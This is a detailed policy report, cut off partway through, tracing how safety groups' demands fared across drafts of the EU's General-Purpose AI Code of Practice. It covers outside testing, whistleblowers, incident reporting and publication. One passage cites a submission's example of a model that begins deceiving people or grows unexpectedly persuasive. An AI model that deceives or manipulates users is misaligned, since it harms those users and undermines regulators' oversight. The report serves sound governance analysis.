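# What civil society asked of the EU's general-purpose AI code, and what each draft did with it, 2024–2026

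## How the Code was written and what safety groups wanted from it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after three public drafts (14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider, meaning a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

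During the drafting, non-profit groups that work on AI safety pressed for four things in particular: assessment of models by people outside the company before release, protection and reporting channels for whistleblowers, reporting of serious incidents by companies, and publication of the documents that describe companies' safety work. The final text has something on each. Small changes of wording between versions determined what happened to each demand and how much of it remained.

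### What the Code is for

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models are mostly in two articles, one of which, Article 53, applies to all providers. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

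Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's most demanding class. Systemic risk here means risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models and that could spread widely, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, gives the provider four tasks:

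- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Neither article specifies how much testing is enough, who should do it or how many days a company has to report an incident. The Act is a kind of product safety law, and such laws normally leave these details to harmonised standards, which are operational rules written by European standards bodies. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses how heavily the Act relies on these standards. None existed yet for general-purpose models, so the Code was meant to fill the gap until they did.

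The Code's legal basis is Article 56 of the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* sets out that the AI Office had to encourage the writing of codes covering at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The deadline was 2 May 2025, which the experts missed by almost ten weeks. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could set common rules itself, which gave providers a reason to keep taking part. The Commission could originally also approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that power.

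Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to deal with the regulator. The European Commission has committed to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It also said that for the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Formal enforcement, such as demands for information, access to models or recalls, could not begin before 2 August 2026 in any case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.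 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

However, in the preamble to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". This is because, under Article 55(2), a company that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must assume the company complies with whatever the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. A company that follows a code may only "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, so the Commission could in principle still find that company in breach.

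The Commission also maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those already in the Act. This was probably the more important limit for the safety groups, because opponents of a proposed rule could argue that the Act did not require it. Demands with less support in the Act's text were therefore easier to reject.

### The legal hooks

Of the safety groups' requests, incident reporting had the strongest basis in the AI Act. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The drafters therefore had little choice about covering the subject, but they could decide the deadlines, the thresholds and the contents of a report.

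The thresholds were awkward because the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, while the Code covers models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, to serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental-rights law. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component inside it, so a model's provider may never learn what went wrong in another firm's product. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents in September of that year, but it covered high-risk AI systems and expressly left out the parallel duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act's definition also does not cover near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, so anyone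 who wanted companies to report those had to ask for more than the Act's wording provides.

Outside assessment had a weaker legal basis. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation without specifying who carries it out. The relevant text is recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A safety group could point to "independent external" and to the same sentence's emphasis on evaluation before a model first goes on the market, but a company could conclude from "or" and "as appropriate" that testing by its own staff was enough. The company has the better case on the plain wording. The safety groups therefore had to argue that internal testing alone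 is not appropriate for the riskiest models, which is an argument about facts as much as about law.

The Act has one sentence on whistleblowers, Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces with its recital. Under it the Whistleblower Directive, the EU's 2019 law for people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through work, "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Unlike a recital, Article 87 is binding, but it has two gaps. First, eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* relays the Commission's clarification that the Directive's protection against retaliation would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee might still have been protected if the concern also fell under an area such as product safety or data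 protection. The second, more lasting gap is that Article 87 concerns infringements, and an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to name a rule that the company has broken. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is unclear whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. A code does not have to cover Article 87, so the drafters could have left whistleblowers out altogether.

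The AI Act offered almost no legal basis for requiring providers to publish their safety documents. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists only one publication duty, the training-content summary, which has little to do with systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk under Article 52(6), as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. But neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to publish its risk assessments, test results or safety policy. Both articles instead place whatever the authorities obtain under them, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules. A group that wanted these documents published had to argue that publication was in the public interest or would help reduce risk.

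### Who wrote it and who took part

Five chairs and eight vice-chairs did the writing. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter, and they split the work among four working groups:

| Working group | Subject | Chair or co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Assessment of systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
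| 3 | Technical mitigation of systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake |

The fourth working group handled most of what the safety groups wanted. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired it, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. The second draft puts the main commitments on all four demands under the governance heading.

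The process opened on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited providers, other businesses, civil society, rights holders and academics to send in views that would inform the first draft. The AI Office later moved the deadline from 10 to 18 September, giving respondents seven weeks, according to the form that the digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) filled in. The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked organisations that wanted to take part in the drafting to come forward by 25 August.

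Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to Lacourt's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory. After each draft the working groups met online, and participants could comment there or in writing. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and the survey on the first draft drew 354. The second draft drew 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The decline was fairly small, given that the second round ran over Christmas, from 19 December to 15 January. By the end the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The three rounds above account for 1,117 of the submissions, so close to 500 came later or by other routes.

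The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes dedicated workshops where providers met the chairs and vice-chairs because they were the Code's "main addressees". The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The Act gives some basis for this separate treatment. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", whereas civil society, industry at large and academia "may support the process". Civil society groups nonetheless came to resent the arrangement. Industry also outnumbered them in the plenary, where the European Partnership for Democracy puts civil society at only 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. The expert chairs answered to neither side and did not decide by vote, but even if they read every comment with equal care, they would have read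 far more from companies than from their critics.

### The safety groups and their neighbours

The organisations behind the four demands are mostly small policy groups that worry about what very capable models might do, or help people do, on a large scale. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. It lobbied on the AI Act well before the Code and has continued on the same theme since. Uuk (2026), commenting for the institute on the Commission's planned enforcement procedures, still asks above all for rigorous and independent evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, has a broader interest in how data and AI affect society but came to similar conclusions on outside assessment. The Berlin technology policy think tank interface took the firmest position on outside assessment in the last drafting round,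 arguing that it should be required by default.

Four more groups belong to the same circle. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. SaferAI, in Paris, focuses on how AI companies manage risk. Pour Demain is a think tank with Swiss roots and a presence in Brussels. The Centre for Future Generations, also in Brussels, studies the effects of fast-moving technologies.

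Partnership on AI is harder to classify because its members include AI companies as well as non-profits. It joined all four working groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published as the Commission endorsed the final text, welcomed external evaluation and incident reporting, and asked for more detail on publishing summaries and for firmer safe harbours. A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside researchers who test its model in good faith.

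Human-rights and child-protection organisations also took part, some more vocally, but their main complaint was about which harms companies would have to look for. CDT Europe (2024) is a Brussels organisation that describes its work as upholding human rights in technology policy. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that discrimination and privacy were not on the list of risks that every Signatory must assess. A joint letter to the Commission, CDT Europe's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), makes the same objection about fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) argues for including risks to elections.

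The rights groups argued mainly about the list of risks, and the safety groups mainly about who checks the company's work and who sees the results. The two camps overlapped. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights organisation WITNESS included the retreat from third-party evaluation by default among its objections to the third draft. But a gain for one camp did not necessarily help the other, because a company could assess every risk on the rights groups' list without giving any outsider access to the model.

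### The demands before any draft existed

The evidence on what the safety groups asked for in the summer of 2024 is indirect. It consists of positions two of them took a year earlier, during the negotiations on the Act, and a survey of experts that appeared a few months after that summer.

In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute made the clearest early statement on outside assessment. It asked for a third-party conformity assessment of foundation models, the older name for general-purpose models. An outside body would have had to approve each model before it reached the market, as with medical devices. The institute also wanted developers to notify the AI Office or national regulators when they began a large training run, and to disclose the computing power involved and the results of capability evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2023)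 argued more generally that letting private corporations police themselves would not sufficiently protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It wanted the AI Office to consult civil society in its talks with providers about planned releases of more advanced systems.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 possible measures would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing, depending on the risk. Between 62% and 87% agreed on independent audits before deployment by auditors with appropriate access to the model. The survey asked only about effectiveness, so an expert could think that audits work and still doubt that there were enough qualified auditors, or that the Act allowed the Code to require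 audits.

The SIIA, an American trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, responded to the same consultation. It supported transparency through model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, but warned that rigid disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and asked for flexibility. The security concern carries some weight against the demand for publication, because a full account of how a model fails could help attackers, but much less against confidential reports to the AI Office.

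In their plainest form, then, the four demands were these:

- **Outside assessment.** An evaluator independent of the provider, with enough access to do the job, tests a model with systemic risk before release, and the provider does not get to decide whether this happens.
- **Whistleblowers.** Staff can raise safety concerns inside the company and with the AI Office, and the company may not punish them for it.
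- **Serious incidents.** Providers report them to the AI Office quickly and by fixed deadlines.
- **Publication.** The public can read how a provider manages systemic risk and what it found in a particular model.

The evidence from before the first draft supports the first of these well and the third reasonably well. It includes nothing direct on whistleblowers, and the disclosure the Ada Lovelace Institute described was largely to regulators, a more modest request than publication. For those two demands, the comments on the drafts are a better guide to what the groups wanted.

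### Telling kept from softened

To track each demand, this report compares the wording of each version of the Code with the next. The second draft has three levels of detail. A Commitment is a general promise, Measures are the steps that fulfil it, and a key performance indicator (KPI) is a way to check a Measure. The first draft, as Lacourt describes it, had measures, sub-measures and KPIs instead, so a new label between those two drafts does not in itself change the substance. A demand counts as kept if the new version binds the same companies to the same thing on the same conditions, even in different words. It counts as strengthened if the duty reaches further or has fewer exceptions, and as softened if the duty remains but with a weaker verb, a later deadline or broader exceptions. "Moved" means that the substance is now elsewhere in the text, for example in a Measure under another Commitment,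 and "dropped" means that no wording for it remains. A demand can be both moved and softened, and shortening the text does not necessarily soften it.

The labels are less reliable for the early drafts. When the chairs released the second draft, five weeks after the first, they warned that an unchanged passage did not mean they had made a decision: "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". They also gave lack of time as the reason KPIs were missing. Changes between the third draft and the final text are better evidence of what the drafters had decided. The wording can show that the text moved towards or away from a demand, but not who caused the change, because the chairs were also meeting providers, representatives of the member states and members of the European Parliament.

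## The first draft, November 2024: all four demands appear in outline

The chairs and vice-chairs released their first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening plenary. It has 22 Measures, and four of them match what the safety groups wanted: Measure 17 on outside assessment, Measure 18 on serious incidents, Measure 19 on whistleblowers and Measure 22 on publication. All four apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

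The chairs admit in the opening pages of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the text is "light in detail". They wanted agreement on the structure first, had not had time to work out detailed proposals, and planned to write the details last so that these would be up to date. Boxes of open questions to participants replace much of the detail, and none of the four Measures has a KPI. The chairs attributed the missing KPIs to lack of time and wrote that this was "not a final decision". However, the Commission promised KPIs in the final draft only "where relevant", in a notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

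Some of the Measures depend on two documents that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to write. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) is a provider's standing account of how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The Safety and Security Report, renamed the Model Report in the final Code, covers a single model.

### Outside assessment

Under Measure 17, Signatories "commit to enable meaningful independent expert risk and mitigation assessment" throughout a model's life, "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". The experts might test the model themselves or review the company's evidence, safeguards, Framework and Report.

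Sub-Measure 17.1, which covers the period before release, is firmer. Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The AI news site The Decoder, in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, read this as a new duty that the AI Act does not contain. That seems right on the wording, because Recital 114 lets a company choose between internal and external testing, and Sub-Measure 17.1 removes that choice. The Decoder also doubted whether the AI Office had the expertise for such tests, and pointed out that outside testers would learn a great deal about the models and have to keep it confidential.

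A company could still have avoided the duty in several ways. The words "as appropriate" in the main Measure arguably apply to the Sub-Measure too. The draft does not define "sufficient" testing or an "appropriate" evaluator. The severity tiers did not exist yet, and under Sub-Measure 9.3 each company would draw up its own.

The chairs' questions suggest they had not settled the principle of independent assessment. They asked when it is appropriate before deployment, and under what conditions it seems "counterproductive or unnecessary". They also asked how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", meaning the shortage of established evaluators. The draft's introductory clauses already contained one possible exception, under which there is "less need for more comprehensive measures" if a new model will probably have the same capabilities as models already in safe use. This is an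 early form of the later exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models.

The duty is weaker after release. Under Sub-Measure 17.2, Signatories would "enable meaningful independent testing", again "as appropriate". This "could include" giving researchers access, resources and "assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity". Such assurances amount to a safe harbour, but the draft lists them only as an example of what a company might do.

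Outsiders also have a role elsewhere in the draft, which matters for later comparisons because a duty can move from one Measure to another:

- Sub-Measure 10.3 calls for qualified third parties to validate key test results, especially for the most severe risks.
- Sub-Measure 10.7 includes open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new dangers without a fixed script, by third parties such as academics and civil society.
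- Under Sub-Measure 14.3, a company's Framework has to set out when a decision to develop or release a model needs outside input or authorisation, including from the AI Office.

### Serious incidents

Measure 18 mostly repeats Article 55(1)(c) of the Act. Signatories would track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The drafters added one limit, counting incidents only "as far as they originate from" the company's own model. That could exclude many cases, because a model's provider may know little about other firms' products.

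Sub-Measure 18.1 goes further than the Act. It requires processes, including designated staff, for reporting "serious incidents and near-misses to the AI Office". Including near-misses was a gain for anyone who wanted regulators to hear of problems before somebody got hurt. But the draft uses the term only once, in a provision about internal processes, and doesn't define it.

Under Sub-Measure 18.2, on response readiness, companies would decide in advance which corrective measures they might take after an incident, and when. The Act requires them only to report possible corrective measures.

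The draft sets no deadline in days. The chairs asked participants whether to keep the Act's system-based definition of a serious incident or find a different one for models. They also asked when a model has "indirectly" led to an incident, and what response is realistic for open-weight models, which providers cannot recall because anyone can download them.

Sub-Measure 20.4 covers risks that have not yet caused an incident. Signatories would notify the AI Office if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise".

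### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower provision is the least detailed of the four, with one sentence and one Sub-Measure. Signatories would set up reporting channels and give "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities". Under Sub-Measure 19.1, they would also tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, "provided such a mailbox is operational".

The draft does not define who or what is "covered". Since the Measure quotes Article 87 of the Act, the word presumably means covered by the Whistleblower Directive. In that case the Measure, like the Directive, would not cover dangers that break no rule. The chairs seem to have had this gap in mind when they asked whether "additional whistleblowing measures" might help companies assess and mitigate systemic risk. The draft mentions non-retaliation only for outside researchers, not for a company's own staff.

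Even so, the inclusion of a Measure meant that the argument in later rounds would be about its content.

### Publication

Of the four demands, publication had the least support in the AI Act, but the draft gave the safety groups more on it than on any other. Measure 22 would make publication the default. Signatories would offer "appropriate public transparency" by publishing their Frameworks and their Safety and Security Reports, and could redact only information that would "substantially increase systemic risk" or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

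Under Measure 13, a Report must include the results of the risk assessment before and after safeguards, evidence of how well the safeguards work, and any cost-benefit analysis the company used to justify release. It also needs enough scientific detail for an outsider to judge the methods. The company must give the AI Office the same copy it used for its own decision. If companies had published that copy with few redactions, the public would have seen much of what their management saw.

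Measure 22 sets no date for publication, though. Under Sub-Measure 20.3, the AI Office would receive each Report before the model went on the market, but the public might have to wait. The draft also doesn't assign anyone to check redactions. The chairs asked what kinds of openness increase systemic risk instead of reducing it. They also asked how burdensome publication would be for companies that already publish model cards and system cards, which are similar descriptions of a whole product.

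### Two weeks for comments

The four working groups discussed the draft between 18 and 21 November, and the plenary met on the 22nd, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Written comments were due at noon on 28 November, which gave participants two weeks, or ten working days. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), the technology trade association CCIA Europe complained about the short time and said it was unclear how anyone could have taken account of hundreds of responses in the roughly two weeks that followed.

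The European Commission's feedback form asked participants to rate every Measure, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". It also asked them to propose a KPI for each, which the drafters had not had time to write. Answers on each of the four Measures were limited to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, compared with 2,000 characters for the Measures on transparency and copyright. Participants could also attach up to five pages of supporting documents.

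The AI Office kept the 354 submissions confidential, so the public evidence on this round is limited to the small and probably unrepresentative part that organisations published themselves. Some of it has little to do with the four demands. COMMUNIA (2024), which campaigns for the public domain, took part in the working group on transparency and copyright.

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor The Future Society appears to have published a submission on this draft, so it is hard to tell what they wanted tightened. The nearest substitute is *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI wanted a formal channel for the public to report incidents and sources of systemic risk. Its example was a user who notices that a model has begun to deceive people or has become unexpectedly persuasive. Such a channel would have helped with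 a weakness in Measure 18, which relies on the company to find out about incidents.

ALLAI also objected to the word "substantial" in Sub-Measure 20.4, because systemic risks are substantial by definition and the word implies that some of them matter less. It opposed the drafters' plan for simplified compliance by small companies, and wanted equally rigorous safety testing from companies of every size. It also complained that the draft required "best-in-class" evaluations without defining the term, which could lead inexperienced providers to do the minimum and think they had complied. It did not comment on Measures 17, 19 or 22.

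CDT Europe had different priorities from the safety groups. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models add much to the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its view, heavy spending on those dangers would be a poor use of companies' limited resources while models were already discriminating against people. It also asked for more disclosure to the firms that build on a model. Under the draft, only the authorities would receive details of a model's design and of how its developer looks for bias in the data.

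The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, represented computer scientists. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) asks for evaluations that others can reproduce and audit. The committee thought government bodies such as the UK and US AI Safety Institutes could support the testing of high-risk models. On response readiness, it wanted corrective measures to be proportionate to the harm done. The committee later counted eight of its twelve recommendations in the second draft.

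Industry objected to outside assessment before the draft appeared. CCIA Europe's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) reports on an October event where the legal expert Yann Padova criticised the AI Office for raising third-party audits in its consultations when the Act had never required them. He also warned the office against handing its core tasks to outside consultants.

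ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published its completed form, which has the most specific objections to the four Measures. ACT wanted the Code to state that independent audits "are not required" and that companies should use them only where the risk calls for it. It feared that a new market would develop for compliance audits that small firms could not afford. It wanted to delete the third-party red teaming in Sub-Measure 10.7 and every reference to near misses, because reports of events below the threshold "stand to serve no public interest". It also wanted to remove Sub-Measure 20.4, arguing that nobody agrees on what counts as a strong reason to expect systemic risk. For Measure 22, it asked the drafters to accept a published model card or system card as full compliance. It left the text boxes on whistleblowing blank.

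The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because Measure 17 would bind only companies whose models pose systemic risk, and very few small firms can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations. The legal argument is harder to answer, because the Act leaves the choice of tester open. ACT overlooked the purpose of near-miss reports, which aviation authorities have collected for decades to prevent accidents. A better objection would have been that no company could know what to report without a definition. If model cards had been enough for Measure 22, most large developers could have continued as before.

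Other critics attacked the draft as a whole. *The EU AI Code of Practice Needs a Makeover*, by the American industry group TechNet, called it both vague and stringent, and raised concerns about sensitive intellectual property. It also complained of a lack of "meaningful engagement with model developers", although the AI Office had held a workshop for providers in October. Hyperdimensional's *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, an essay that also served as a formal comment, traced the difficulty to the Act, to which legislators had added a placeholder on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. This helps explain why the Act left so much for the Code to decide.

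After reviewing the comments, the drafters "expanded the Code's provisions" in the second draft, as the European Commission put it there.

### The baseline

These are the four provisions as they stood in November 2024:

| Demand | What Signatories would do | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment (Measure 17) | "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment"; enable independent testing afterwards | "as appropriate"; no definition of a suitable evaluator |
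| Serious incidents (Measure 18) | Report serious incidents "without undue delay"; set up processes to report near misses as well; plan corrective measures in advance | Only incidents that originate from the company's model; no deadline in days; no definition of a near miss |
| Whistleblowers (Measure 19) | Set up channels; give "appropriate" protections; tell employees about the AI Office mailbox | Only "covered persons and activities"; no explicit ban on retaliation; no duty to mention the mailbox until it is operational |
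| Publication (Measure 22) | Publish the Framework and the Safety and Security Reports | Redactions for systemic risk or commercial sensitivity; no date for publication |

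## The second draft, December 2024: the drafters explain whom they listened to

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first. After most Commitments, the drafters added a box explaining what they had changed and what feedback had prompted the change. The boxes identify commenters only by type, such as "providers" or "some respondents", but they are the best public evidence of who influenced the text because the AI Office kept the comments confidential. However, the drafters' account of their changes on near misses and redactions does not match the wording of the two drafts.

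The drafters also renumbered the provisions, so that outside assessment became Commitment 16, serious incidents Commitment 17, whistleblowers Commitment 18 and publication Commitment 21. They included KPIs for the first time, though the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes these as only preliminary examples. The usual wording changed from "Signatories will" to "Signatories commit to". In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, the policy analyst Laura Caroli takes this as a signal to industry that the Code is voluntary. The change probably makes little practical difference, since either wording binds only the companies that sign.

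### Testing before release

The first draft asked for independent testing of every model with systemic risk before release, qualified by "as appropriate". In the European Commission's second draft, Signatories "commit to having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" before a model goes on the market. The duty now covers only some of a model's risks, and the company works out which ones. For each systemic risk it has identified, it needs an external assessor if either of these is true:

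- The company cannot provide sufficient evidence that the model adds no risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market.
- The company lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work requires information that is sensitive for national security.

A company can meet the evidence test by showing that its model is similar to one already on the market. Under Commitment 10, two models are similar only if their architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and several other features match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect "a very similar risk profile". A company in doubt can ask the AI Office. But the draft also accepts other kinds of evidence and puts no limits on them, so a company with a quite different model could still argue that the model adds no risk.

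A company that needs an external assessor but cannot find a qualified one after "a good faith effort" may rely on its own assessment and justify this in the Model Report. A good-faith effort includes starting the search early and giving early notice to any assessor it finds. Measure 6.1 also requires companies to tell evaluators about upcoming work before the final training run begins, which would make it harder to claim at the last minute that no evaluator was available.

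The drafters drew all this as a decision tree, which a company would go through separately for each risk. In words, the tree is roughly this:

1. Can the company show that the model adds no risk of this kind to what is already on the EU market? If it can't, it skips to question 3.
2. Does the company have the expertise and information to assess the risk itself? If it does, an internal assessment is enough.
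3. Can the company find a qualified external assessor? If it can, the assessor carries out the relevant parts of the assessment. If it can't, the company's own staff do the work and the Model Report explains why.

The first draft did not specify who was suitable to do the testing. Under the second, the AI Office could do it, as could any assessor it had recognised, including a government body. Anyone else would need expertise in the particular risk, technical skill in evaluating models where relevant, adequate information security and sufficient independence from the provider. The provider would still choose the assessor, but would have to justify its choice in the Model Report unless the AI Office had already recognised that assessor.

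Assessors would get enough access, information, time and resources to do the job. They could report their results independently, and the company could not punish them by cutting off access. The company would include their reports in its Model Report and consider them when deciding on release. It could reject their advice but would have to record where it disagreed.

### Two invented models

A company that already sells a model in the EU might train a successor with the same architecture and safeguards, similar data and about the same computing power, and find that it scores about as well as the old model on general benchmarks. One of the five risks that every Signatory must examine is cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale attacks on computer systems. For this risk, the company can cite the old model as evidence that the new one adds no risk. Its own security engineers can test hacking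 ability, so it doesn't need outside testers.

Nuclear weapons are different because nobody at the company has clearance to see the classified information needed to judge how dangerous the successor's answers are. The company therefore needs an external assessor, probably a government body, even though the successor is similar to the old model.

Suppose another company's model can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and no model already on the EU market can. The company cannot show that the model adds no cyber risk, so it needs an external assessor for that risk, however good its own security team is. If every qualified assessor is busy, the company can release the model after an internal assessment and explain why in the Model Report. It could still assess the risk of illegal discrimination internally if it has the expertise and can show that the new skill does not affect that risk.

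These cases are easy because the facts are clear. In practice, the company would be the first to judge whether its own evidence was "sufficient". The AI Office would see the reasoning in the Model Report, which the company need not submit until the model goes on the market, so any objection might come after the model was already on sale.

The comparison with existing models is also a problem because the draft does not require those models to have been externally assessed. In the hacking example, the first company might find no assessor and release its model without external assessment. Competitors with equally capable models could then cite that release as evidence that their own models added no risk.

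### What the drafters said about the dispute

The drafters describe the change to Measure 16.1 as a response to two opposed groups. Providers worried that there were too few established assessors, called the assessments potentially "unnecessary and onerous", and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a model could not reach the market without an outsider's approval. Some respondents wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Others continued to call for "sufficient, mandatory external testing before deployment". All of them wanted more detail on who would count as an adequate assessor.

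The drafters responded by specifying when external assessment is appropriate, in line with their reading of recital 114. To ease fears of pre-approval, they pointed out that companies are free to disagree with assessors and that the results are due only at deployment. The first draft would have required each report to go to the AI Office before release. Under Measure 19.4 of the second, sending it two weeks early is only "encouraged", a change the drafters also attribute to providers' concerns. They also did not require assessors to be based in the EU, which is a reasonable answer to the shortage because companies can use assessors elsewhere.

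The second draft softened the demand for outside assessment before release, although its text is much clearer. Caroli calls this probably the most notable change in industry's favour and describes the cases that still need an external assessor as "only residual". CCIA Europe, however, complained on the day of publication that the draft had revived mandatory third-party assessment after lawmakers had rejected it. The complaint had some basis, since a duty remained in some cases, but the drafters had moved much closer to the association's position.

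Other parts of the draft also reduced the role of outsiders. The first draft included open-ended red teaming by third parties. Under the new Measure 10.7, such exploratory work need only include the "perspectives" of civil society, and the measure's KPI counts internal staff hours. Qualified third parties no longer have to validate key test results, although one KPI sets a target of reproducing half of the evaluations for the highest risk tier. Measure 13.4 requires a company's Framework to state whether outsiders have a say in release decisions, but the drafters stress that companies do not have to give them one.

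### Testing after release

In the second draft, Measure 16.2 commits providers of closed models to a safe harbour for external assessors, whereas the first draft mentioned a promise not to retaliate against researchers only as an example of what a company might do. Assessors who follow agreed rules get "secure and non-restrictive access" to the released model, and companies may not restrict what they publish as long as they disclose their findings responsibly. Releasing an open-source model under a free licence counts as giving access.

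The KPIs add most of the detail:

- Assessors get access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances.
- A written policy lets them publish their findings after a 60-day notification period.
- A safe-harbour policy protects them from legal or financial consequences if they act in good faith and follow the rules.
- The company runs a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws, with money or computing time.

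The 60 days would presumably let a company fix a problem before the details became public, as is common with software vulnerabilities. But Measure 16.2 itself sets no such period, so the only deadlines for outside researchers are in the least settled part of the draft. The draft also doesn't make clear whether these assessors have to meet the criteria in Measure 16.1. If they don't, a company might have to deal with requests from almost anyone.

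The drafters report that few respondents had objected to post-release testing in the first draft, so they used the second to explain what a safe harbour might involve. The new wording clearly strengthened this part of the demand, even leaving aside the KPIs.

### Serious incidents

Commitment 17 still has no deadline in days. What counts as "undue delay" depends on how serious the incident is, whether it is still going on, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it.

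The second draft widened the scope of incident reporting in one respect. The first draft covered incidents only "as far as they originate from" the company's model. Under the second, Signatories set aside enough resources to investigate "any suspicion" of their model's "direct or indirect" involvement, and report the incident if they confirm that involvement. This better suits models built into other firms' products.

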